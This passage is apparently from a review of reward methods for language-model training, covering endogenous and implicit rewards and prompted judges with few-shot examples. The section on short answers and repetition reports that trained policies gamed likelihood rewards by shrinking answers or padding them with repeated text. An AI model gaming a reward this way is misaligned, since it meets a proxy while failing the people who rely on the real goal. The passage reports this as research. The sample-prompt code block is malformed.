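Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in the hard comparisons has the more elaborate style. They compared the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5 7B with judges made by prompting the same model. They also list the scores of reward models trained on preference data. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Source of the reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Easy | Hard | Average |
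|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Prompted yes/no verifier, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Prompted pairwise judge, Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Trained reward model, Skywork 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 89.0 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Trained reward model, Nemotron 340B | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

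The endogenous reward's average of 70.2% is clearly higher than the prompted judges' and matches the best trained model's, which is a strong result for a method that needs no training. But the prompted judges had to answer immediately, without a rationale. The endogenous reward also ties with Skywork only because of the chat questions, since it is behind in the other three domains. Likelihood may do so well on chat because many of the wrong answers contain a swapped word, which gets a low probability if it is out of place.

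On the hard comparisons, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, no better than guessing and 8.4 points below the prompted verifier. Its accuracy fell by 37.5 points from easy to hard, while the verifier's fell by 12.9, so the endogenous reward depends much more on style than the verifier does. Skywork, which was trained on preference pairs, had an even larger drop, so that training does not remove the dependence on style by itself.

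The benchmark scores also do not test the formula that the theory supports, which adds up the token rewards with equal weight. Li and colleagues instead gave each token 0.93 times the weight of the one before, down to a minimum of 0.03, reached at about the fiftieth token. With unequal weights, the state values no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on the overall level of the logits, which next-token training does not determine. Li and colleagues explain the weighting by saying that early tokens influence later ones, but they give no results for the equally weighted sum.

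Li and colleagues used two other benchmarks to test whether the reward follows a criterion in the prompt. On Multifaceted-Bench, which contains many different user preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, against 56.9% for the pairwise judge. The other benchmark has preferences from four domains. They put a description of one domain into the prompt and measured accuracy on all four. Every description worked best on its own domain. For example, with the academic description, accuracy was 76.9% on academic preferences and 52.6% on entertainment. With the entertainment description, it was 30.4% on academic preferences and 72.1% on entertainment.

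In-context learning can therefore change the reward, just as it changes a judge's verdicts. A prompt that asks for academic writing raises the reward of academic-sounding answers by making them more probable, so this test is weaker evidence that the reward distinguishes good academic answers from bad ones.

### Training on the reward

Li and colleagues then used the reward to train a policy. Both the policy and the reward came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the copy that supplied the reward stayed frozen. After training, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest was on the AIME 2024 competition problems, from 19.0% to 20.4%. On MATH-500, the score rose from 63.0% to 67.4%.

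These gains probably did not come from better judgement of the answers. In this experiment, each token had 0.95 times the weight of the one before, with no minimum, so the first 50 tokens carried at least 92% of the total weight. If a solution gave its final answer at the 200th token, that token's weight was about 0.00004, and whether the answer was right could barely affect the reward.

Some of the gain that Li and colleagues reported may also come from the model getting used to the prompt format. They used the official chat template, which marks who is speaking in a conversation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that this template hurts Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no training on conversations. Without any reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it, which is higher than the 67.4% that Li and colleagues reached after training.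 The template cannot explain the whole gain, because removing it only brought the untrained model to 14.7% on Minerva, well short of the 22.8% that Li and colleagues reached after training.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that only correct rewards gave reliable gains on newly generated arithmetic problems.

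The cause is still disputed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has, because some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour. On either account, an improvement on MATH-500 does not show that the reward was informative. Li and colleagues did not compare their reward with random rewards, so it is unclear how much of their 5.8-point gain came from the endogenous reward.

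### Why likelihood training sharpens a model

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, worked out what training on a likelihood reward does. If the reward is the log-probability under the starting model π₀, and the usual penalty for drifting from π₀ has strength β, the best policy is:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

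Training raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one, so the answers stay in the same order from most to least likely. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, the power is 2, and the new probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Accuracy rises from 50% to 66% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 24% if the second is correct.

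Tomihari and Sato prove that the effect of sharpening on answer quality depends on the covariance between the true reward and the log-probability. Sharpening helps on a prompt if better answers tend to be more probable, and hurts if they tend to be less probable. They tested this by scoring answers to MATH-500 with artificial rewards designed to correlate with likelihood to different degrees. The benefit of sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance. When they sharpened a model with random weights, the likelihood of its answers rose but its accuracy stayed at zero.

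Likelihood is a useful signal of correctness for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, although Tomihari and Sato do not fully rule out that the model had seen the problems before. Normal sampling gave 50.8% accuracy. Picking whichever of four answers had the highest average log-probability per token gave 68.0%. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.25, which sharpens each token's probabilities, gave 68.3% without any training. An increase from 63.0% to 67.4% on the same test therefore does not require the model to have learned new mathematics.

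*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studied sharpening by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the reward. On 22 problems, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model's confidence in that answer grew. The most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

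On a larger training set of about 17,000 problems, rewards based on the model's own confidence first improved its accuracy and later reduced it. Changing the training settings affected when accuracy began to fall, but it eventually fell under nearly every setting. The reward came from the model being trained and changed as that model learned. The frozen reward that Li and colleagues used prevents this feedback loop, but it still favours whatever had high probability under the starting model.

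*LC-ERD* tries to correct the reward by adding a measure of agreement. It samples several solutions to each problem, keeps those whose endings pass a check, and combines them into a consensus, giving more weight to the more probable ones. It then penalises the policy for departing from this consensus. Chen and colleagues report accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% higher than with standard endogenous rewards. However, the check on the endings uses information that likelihood doesn't contain, so the improvement doesn't show that a model's probabilities alone are enough.

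### Short answers and repetition

A plain sum of log-probabilities also favours short answers. Every token has a probability of at most 1, so its log-probability is zero or negative, and adding a token can never raise the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a sum of −6.9 and twenty give −13.9, so the longer answer scores lower even though its tokens are just as probable.

A policy can exploit this by writing less. When *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* used the probability of the whole answer as the reward, the model's answers became overly brief. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens corrects for length, giving −0.69 for both answers in the example, but it allows a different form of reward hacking. Models trained on this average log-probability padded their answers with repeated text, because once a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition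 is easy to predict and raises the average.

The weighting that Li and colleagues used also reduces the penalty on length, because late tokens count for little. It may even have reversed the bias against long answers. The detailed answers in RM-Bench are longer than the concise ones, so a plain sum should score the concise answers higher and do better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, but the endogenous reward did better on the easy ones.

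### The implicit reward of direct preference optimisation

Another way to get a reward from an answer's probability is to compare two models. This comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), whose derivation begins with the same kind of penalised training. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under a reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for r gives:

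$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers, as V(x) does in the endogenous reward. The first term is the implicit reward. DPO adjusts π until the implicit rewards fit the preference pairs. The reference is usually the model before DPO training.

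DPO's implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, so it can rank answers differently from plain likelihood. Suppose DPO raises one answer from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers another from 0.20 to 0.10. With β = 1, the first has an implicit reward of 0.69 and the second −0.69, although the second is still fifty times as probable. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes the advantage of answers that were already common before training. However, DPO needs preference pairs, which the endogenous reward was meant to avoid.

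### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

An implicit reward model and an ordinary scalar reward model can use the same language model, preference pairs and loss. The only difference is that the implicit model computes the reward from token probabilities, while the scalar model computes it from the language model's internal state after processing the answer. Earlier studies nevertheless found that implicit reward models are usually less accurate on new data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

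One existing explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task to learn. Raising an answer's reward also raises its probability, so the model might have to learn to write correct answers in order to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes in which only one was a valid cycle.

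On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid cycle in 99.3% of pairs, slightly more than the scalar reward model's 98.0%. When Razin and colleagues asked the same implicit model to write cycles itself, it produced no correct ones. This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises a correct route's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, its reward rises by 2.3 (with β = 1), but the model will still almost never write it. The need to generate answers therefore does not explain why implicit reward models are less accurate in other tests.

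Razin and colleagues trace the problem to how each type of model learns. When a scalar reward model trains on a preferred answer, it also raises the reward of other answers with a similar internal state. These states reflect meaning, so the reward of a paraphrase usually rises too. An implicit reward model instead raises the probability of the particular tokens in the answer. The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so raising the probability of "certainly" takes probability from the alternatives, including "definitely". Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward of another answer that means the same thing.

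They showed the effect with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained both types of reward model to prefer agreement. Both types ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones averaged about 2% accuracy. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models nearly always preferred the paraphrases that disagreed.

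The gap was smaller with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat or mathematics and tested them on several kinds of new answers.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
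| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and as well or better when the subject changed. After training on chat, they led by almost ten points on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for that advantage.

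These results do not apply directly to the endogenous reward, because the models in these experiments learned from preference pairs and the endogenous reward uses no such training. But removing the reference model did not close the gap, so the weakness does not come from the ratio. The endogenous reward also sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and can give different scores to two answers with the same meaning.

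Li and colleagues present a judge that answers "Yes" or "No" as a special case of their theory, since its reward is also the probability of some text. But that text is only the word "Yes", and the judge reads the answer it is judging as part of its prompt. Razin and colleagues also trained reward models that work like this, and found that their main conclusions about scalar reward models held for these judges too.

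## Defining the reward with a few examples or a description

A likelihood reward favours outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, whereas a prompt lets a person choose what to reward. Kwon and colleagues put a description or a few examples of the desired behaviour into a prompt for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and used its judgements as the reward for training agents. A single example was sometimes enough to convey the desired behaviour. Lee and colleagues later found that adding examples to a judge model's prompt often made its judgements slightly worse. Research on how in-context learning works can explain much of the difference between these results.

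### The four-part prompt

Kwon and colleagues build their prompt from four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the agent just did, and a question about whether this behaviour meets the objective. A prompt in this form might read:

```
Task: One player proposes how to split a sum of money.
The other player accepts or rejects the offer. If they
reject it, neither player gets anything.
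```

An example used to define the reward might describe a responder who was offered $20 out of $100 and rejected it, then label the rejection desirable because a fifth of the money is too small a share.

Behaviour: The responder was offered $45 out of $150
and accepted it.

Question: Was this desirable?
```

The user writes the objective once, before training starts. After each round, a small program turns the record of the game into the sentence about the agent's behaviour. A second program searches GPT-3's reply for "Yes" or "No" and returns a reward of 1 or 0. If it finds neither word, training skips that round.

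In most of the experiments, Kwon and colleagues also wrote a true reward function, which GPT-3 never saw. They used it to measure label accuracy, which is the share of GPT-3's rewards that match the true ones during training, and agent accuracy, which is how often the trained agent does what the true function rewards.

### One explained example in the Ultimatum Game

The sample prompt describes the Ultimatum Game, in which the agent plays the responder and learns which offers to reject. People often reject unfair offers, though a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer. Kwon and colleagues defined five users with different standards. One rejects any share below 30%, and another rejects any share below 60%. Two others reject unfair offers, one if they are below $10 and the other if they are below $100. The fifth rejects everything except an equal split.

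Researchers compared GPT-3 with a small neural network trained on the same examples, encoded as numbers. With ten examples and no explanations, GPT-3 and the network labelled new offers about equally well. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the network got worse. When they removed the explanation, GPT-3's label accuracy fell by an average of 31.67 points, and the accuracy of the agents trained on its labels fell by 28.8 points.

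The explanation matters because a single example fits several rules. A user who rejects 20% of the money might want at least 30% or at least 60%, and an explanation can show which. The network could not read the explanation, so GPT-3 had more information in that comparison. When both had the same ten examples without explanations, GPT-3 had no clear advantage. Language helped GPT-3 by letting the user convey the criterion with fewer examples.

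### Named objectives in matrix games

Some objectives already have a name. In a matrix game, two players each choose between two actions, which gives four possible outcomes with a payoff for each player. Kwon and colleagues used four well-known games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Their prompt contained no examples. It listed the outcomes and asked which of them met a named objective:

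- the highest total payoff;
- equal payoffs;
- Rawlsian fairness, which means the best result for the worse-off player;
- Pareto-optimality, which means that neither player can gain unless the other loses.

The prompt also told GPT-3 to think step by step and supplied the opening words of a definition for it to complete. GPT-3 defined three of the objectives correctly and got Rawlsian fairness partly right. It had more trouble applying the definitions, with an average label accuracy of 61%, compared with 19% when the prompt left out the objective.

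Accuracy fell for most objectives when the researchers moved the payoffs to different pairs of actions. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard versions of these games in its training data, so some of the 61% may come from memorization. They also chose the prompt's wording by trying it on one of the four games, so that game is a weaker test.

### Negotiation styles from three examples

The third task, DealOrNoDeal, is a negotiation of up to 100 steps in which two agents, Alice and Bob, divide some books, hats and balls. Each agent has private values for the items, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers trained Alice against a fixed Bob to negotiate in four styles: versatile (never repeating a proposal), stubborn (repeating the same one), competitive (finishing with more points than Bob) and push-over (finishing with fewer).

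The prompt named the style without defining it and gave three sample negotiations, each with a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation. GPT-3 then labelled 90% of Alice's negotiations correctly. A neural network trained on the same three examples labelled 50% correctly, and it needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3.

Kwon and colleagues tested how changes to the prompt affected GPT-3's accuracy on the stubborn style, which was 97% with the original prompt. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms such as "headstrong" and "froward" gave 91% on average, and using other sample negotiations gave 93%. Changing or removing the explanations lowered accuracy the most, to 79%.

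The researchers also ran a pilot study with ten people, in which there was no true reward function to compare against. Each person chose a style, sometimes one they had thought of themselves, such as "polite" or "considerate", and then picked and explained three examples. The researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the verdicts reversed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the first agent 3.72 for matching their style and the second 1.56. GPT-3 must therefore have used the verdicts in the examples, since reversing them would have made no difference if it had relied only on its prior knowledge of words like "polite".

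### Accurate labels and accurate agents

The averages for the three tasks show that a judge's label accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well the agent it trains performs. The baseline is the neural network in the first and last rows and a prompt without an objective in the middle row.

| Task | Label accuracy, GPT-3 | Label accuracy, comparison | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, comparison | Agent accuracy, true reward |
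|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents did much better than the labels because an agent needs to find only one correct outcome. In Kwon and colleagues' version of Chicken, the payoffs are 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0 and 0, so three outcomes tie for the highest total. If GPT-3 names only the first, its answer is incomplete, but an agent that learns to reach that outcome is always right.

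For the versatile style, by contrast, GPT-3 and the neural network had similar label accuracy, but the network trained a much worse agent. About 70% of Alice's negotiations during the network's training were not versatile, and the network output "no" 96% of the time. A rule that always output "no" would be right about 70% of the time, but it would give every negotiation a reward of zero, so the agent would never learn versatile behaviour. Measuring accuracy separately on versatile and other negotiations would reveal the problem, because this rule would score 0% on the versatile ones.

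Replacing GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2 had a similar effect. Its labels were 15 points less accurate on average, but the agents trained on them were 49 points less accurate. GPT-2's labels were 24 points more accurate than the neural network's, but it trained slightly worse agents.

A single verdict on a long negotiation also leaves the agent to work out which steps earned it. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses in-context learning to spread an existing reward over the steps. After an episode, a language model reads what happened from a given step onwards and writes advice for that step. A program adds the advice to the policy's prompt and compares the probability of each action before and after. Apart from a constant for each step, the estimated advantage of action a in state s is:

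$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{advice})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

If the advice raises the probability of "move left" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of "move right" from 0.8 to 0.4, their log-ratios are 1.10 and −0.69. The formula resembles DPO's implicit reward, except that the second set of probabilities comes from changing the prompt rather than from training. In a simple game of fetching a key and opening a door, this method needed about a hundredth as many samples as averaging the results of many episodes. The method still needs the game to provide the original reward.

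### When examples lower agreement with people

Kwon and colleagues tested small games with simple hidden rules. Lee and colleagues tested the kind of judgment used to train chatbots. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, judge 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled preference pairs for each of three tasks. In the first, it chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. In the other two, it chose the more helpful or the more harmless of two assistant replies.

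The base prompt essentially asks which answer is better. The detailed prompt adds instructions like those that human annotators receive, such as definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage for summaries. Lee and colleagues picked examples by hand to cover a range of topics. They also had the model judge every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, to reduce position bias. The table shows how well the judge agreed with people.

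| Prompt | Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, with reasoning | 0 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |
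| Detailed, with reasoning | 0 | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 1 | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 2 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

With this many pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points, so the fall from 76.1% to 75.7% on summaries could be chance. The fall from 77.4% to 69.8% with eight examples and the rise from 69.4% to 72.1% on harmlessness are both far too large to be chance.

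Lee and colleagues suggest that examples did not help because the judge had already learned what makes a good summary or a helpful reply, so the examples only distracted it. Poorly chosen examples do not seem to explain the result on summaries. Lee and colleagues repeated the one-example test ten times with different random examples, and the best result was 76.1%, the same as with no example. Length limits do not explain it either, because every prompt fit within the model's context window.

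### Reasoning, averaging and model size

With the base prompt, asking for a rationale raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points on each task. With the detailed prompt and no examples, the gain was 0.6 points on summaries and almost nothing on the other tasks. With two examples in the detailed prompt, however, asking for a rationale lowered agreement on harmlessness from 71.6% to 69.2%.

Lee and colleagues also sampled 16 rationales for each pair and averaged the resulting judgment distributions. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% with one rationale at temperature 0 to 76.2% with 16 at temperature 0.3 and 72.8% with 16 at temperature 1.0. Using four rationales instead of 16 made almost no difference. One rationale sampled at temperature 1.0 attributed a mistake to the wrong summary.

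The loss may come entirely from weaker rationales rather than from averaging, because the single rationale was generated at temperature 0 and the others at higher temperatures. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 13.5 points, to 85.8%, by averaging several scores and using criteria written for each kind of task. Adding context meant to calibrate the judge's scores also helped, but improved accuracy less for its cost.

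The judge's size affected agreement more than the choice of prompt did, among prompts with up to two examples. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra-Small. Position bias accounts for part of the gap. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the large model chose the same position again in 18% of cases and the extra-small model in 56%.

### What the labels achieved in training

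Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Large's labels to train scalar reward models, then trained extra-small PaLM 2 policies on the rewards. People compared these policies' answers with those of the starting policy and a policy trained on human labels. The trained policies wrote longer answers, which can sway evaluators, so the table also gives win rates corrected for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, corrected |
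|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels against starting policy | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting policy | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Judge's labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

People rated the harmlessness of each answer separately. They found 64% of the starting policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on the judge's labels. The judge's labels cost an estimated $0.06 each, compared with $0.67 for a human label. On the summary task, adding the judge's labels to human labels brought no further gain.

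On all three tasks, the reward models trained on human labels predicted new human choices better than those trained on the judge's labels. On helpfulness, for example, their accuracies were 76.0% and 67.8%, respectively. But the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model were about equally good.

In a comparison of two prompts for labeling summaries, the less accurate reward model produced the policy that people preferred. The base prompt's labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and the detailed prompt with reasoning reached 78.0%. People preferred the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after correcting for length, although its reward model was 74.2% accurate and the other was 77.9% accurate. This is one pair of policies, and Lee and colleagues say that firm conclusions need more experiments.

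Even a weak judge can be useful. The extra-small model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but the policy trained on its labels beat the starting policy 68% of the time. When the same judge scored each new summary directly during training, the resulting policy beat the starting policy 74% of the time. In a head-to-head comparison, people preferred the directly scored policy 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length). Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct scoring worked better. It avoids the errors of learning a separate reward model from the judge's labels. It also avoids staleness, where a reward model trained on the starting policy's summaries has to score summaries that look less and less like them.

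### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Examples can help a model in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it learned in pretraining, then applies that earlier learning. In task learning, it learns a new rule from how the examples pair inputs with labels.

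If a prompt contains several replies labelled "polite" or "rude", a model can recognise the task from the words alone, and shuffling the labels might barely change its judgments. If the labels are instead "1" and "2", and every reply labelled "1" mentions a price, the model can't rely on pretraining for the answer and has to infer the rule from the examples. The paper isolates this process, task learning, by replacing the labels with characters that have no clear meaning.

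The two abilities also seem to depend on different parts of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads move the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and others turn it towards the correct label within that set. Removing the first type stopped the model from recognising the task, while removing the second mainly made its answers less accurate. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is correlated with worse in-context learning.

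This distinction fits most of the results. GPT-3 had already learned the concept "Pareto-optimal", so the prompt needed no examples. General knowledge can't reveal that a particular user rejects offers below 30%, so the examples and explanations had to supply that rule. PaLM 2 had already learned a usable concept of a good summary, and a few examples could add little.

Harmlessness looks like an exception, because judging it should also be a familiar task. The wording of Lee and colleagues' prompt may explain the exception, though they did not test this. The prompt tells the judge to choose the more harmful reply but ends with "Preferred Response=". In one of its examples, the "preferred" reply explains how to embezzle money. Without examples, a judge may sometimes follow the ordinary meaning of "preferred" and name the harmless reply. One example would clear up this confusion without teaching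 the judge anything about harm.

Examples can also introduce errors. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier research on recency bias, which makes a model give more weight to text near the end of the prompt. Eight long examples push the opening instructions further from the verdict, which may have contributed to the fall to 69.8%. Models also favour some labels regardless of the content. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked several models to pick a random number from 1 to 10, and each favoured different numbers. Examples that nearly all have the same verdict could strengthen such a bias, so Kwon and colleagues made sure their three sample negotiations did not all have the same answer.

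### Examples of one person's judgments

If examples help mainly with rules that a model cannot already know, they should be most useful for personal criteria. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data that Lee and colleagues used. Thirty-two trained annotators judged 100 pairs per task and could answer "neutral". They then watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. Four language models predicted each annotator's verdicts on new pairs, using one to eight of that person's earlier judgments as examples.

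A person's own examples helped more than other people's. On harmlessness, accuracy was 47.7% with the person's own examples and 45.0% with someone else's. On helpfulness, it was 51.5% with their own and 47.1% with someone else's. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33.3%.

Explanations were again the most useful addition. Adding the annotators' reasons to their verdicts raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Adding a log of their clicks and reading times lowered accuracy. On harmlessness, accuracy rose from 44.4% with one example to 50.0% with four, but only to 50.3% with eight. The best consistent set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples with explanations, scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model without examples.

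But the models learned only a little about each person. Always predicting a person's most common answer did about as well on average as the language models. On pairs where a person disagreed with the majority, the models were right 36% to 37% of the time, barely above chance. People who often chose "neutral" on helpfulness were especially hard to predict. The method may therefore pick up how readily someone states a preference more than what that person values.

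*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether judges could predict real users' satisfaction with parts of a personalised research tool. Judges given three or six examples in the prompt did no better than judges given none, and removing the definitions of the measures did not help either. A few examples therefore do not guarantee that a judge will learn what a user wants.

### Criteria that contradict the judge's training

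An unusual criterion is harder for a judge to apply when it contradicts something the judge learned in training than when it is only new to the judge. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of an unsafe request in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. One definition allowed any mention of self-harm but banned any mention of sexual content. Another banned even neutral information on sensitive topics, so a question about where to find help with self-harm counted as unsafe.

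The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on a set of requests in four languages, but the judges changed only about 5%. Leaving out the safety definition barely changed their accuracy under the standard rules, so their verdicts came mostly from training. A developer who writes a custom safety rule into a reward prompt may therefore train the policy on the judge's old rule instead.

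Most judge models could follow a new rule unrelated to their usual safety standard. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, they classified harmless requests almost perfectly. But Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, misclassified 15% to 45% of requests that were dangerous but allowed under the sports rule.

Judges followed the altered definitions more closely when the labels were neutral. Alloula and colleagues kept those definitions but removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the requests into classes "1" and "2". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer than the definitions required. This suggests that the words "safe" and "unsafe" lead a judge to treat the task as a familiar one and apply what it learned in training, and that neutral labels make it rely more on the prompt.

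Context also helped when the judges lacked knowledge. For requests with recent slang, adding a definition raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06. Alloula and colleagues tested descriptions but not examples of the altered rules, so examples might shift the judges further.

### Many examples and better-chosen ones

Longer context windows allow far more examples than Lee and colleagues used. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score solutions to school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Without examples, two runs of the same prompt gave different scores for nearly half of the solutions. Adding examples made the scores more consistent when the examples included a written evaluation, but examples with only questions and answers had almost no effect.

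Consistency is a weak sign of quality, since a judge that gave every solution a 7 would be perfectly consistent. Song and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o to compare evaluations it had written with and without examples, and it preferred those written with many. The evaluations in the examples also came from a model, not people, so they could make the judge more consistent without bringing it closer to human judgment.

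*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that a few examples made GPT-4's verdicts more consistent but left its agreement with people about the same. When the two answers swapped places, GPT-4 kept its verdict on 77.5% of pairs with the examples, up from 65.0% without them.

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) gave judges one example for each possible score, chosen from those on which the human evaluators had agreed. In most cases, this barely improved the judges' agreement with people. One exception was the fluency of summaries, where Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. The low starting figure suggests that the model was using the scale differently from people, which an example of each score can correct.

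There is less research on how to choose examples for judges. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes ALLURE, a method that repeatedly adds cases where the judge's verdict was furthest from the reference. This should work better than adding typical cases if the judge already handles those well. Another option is to choose examples that resemble the case being judged. However, *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that similar examples did not affect whether a model recognised the task, so any benefit would have to come from the model learning the rule more precisely.

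### Longer prompts for current judges

Most of these experiments used models now several generations old. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They compared a minimal prompt, a short prompt with three or four examples, and a long prompt with more examples, detailed rules and a step-by-step procedure.

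In one test, the judges rated how positive or toxic a sentence was. The researchers compared these ratings with human ones using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect. For positivity, alpha was about 0.96 with every prompt. For toxicity, it rose from 0.910 with the minimal prompt to 0.941 with the long one. Most of this gain came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges tended to rate toxicity too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges read zero as "neutral" and not as the middle of the scale. The longer prompts made clear what each number meant, and the examples seem to have done the same for Claude 3 Sonnet on fluency.

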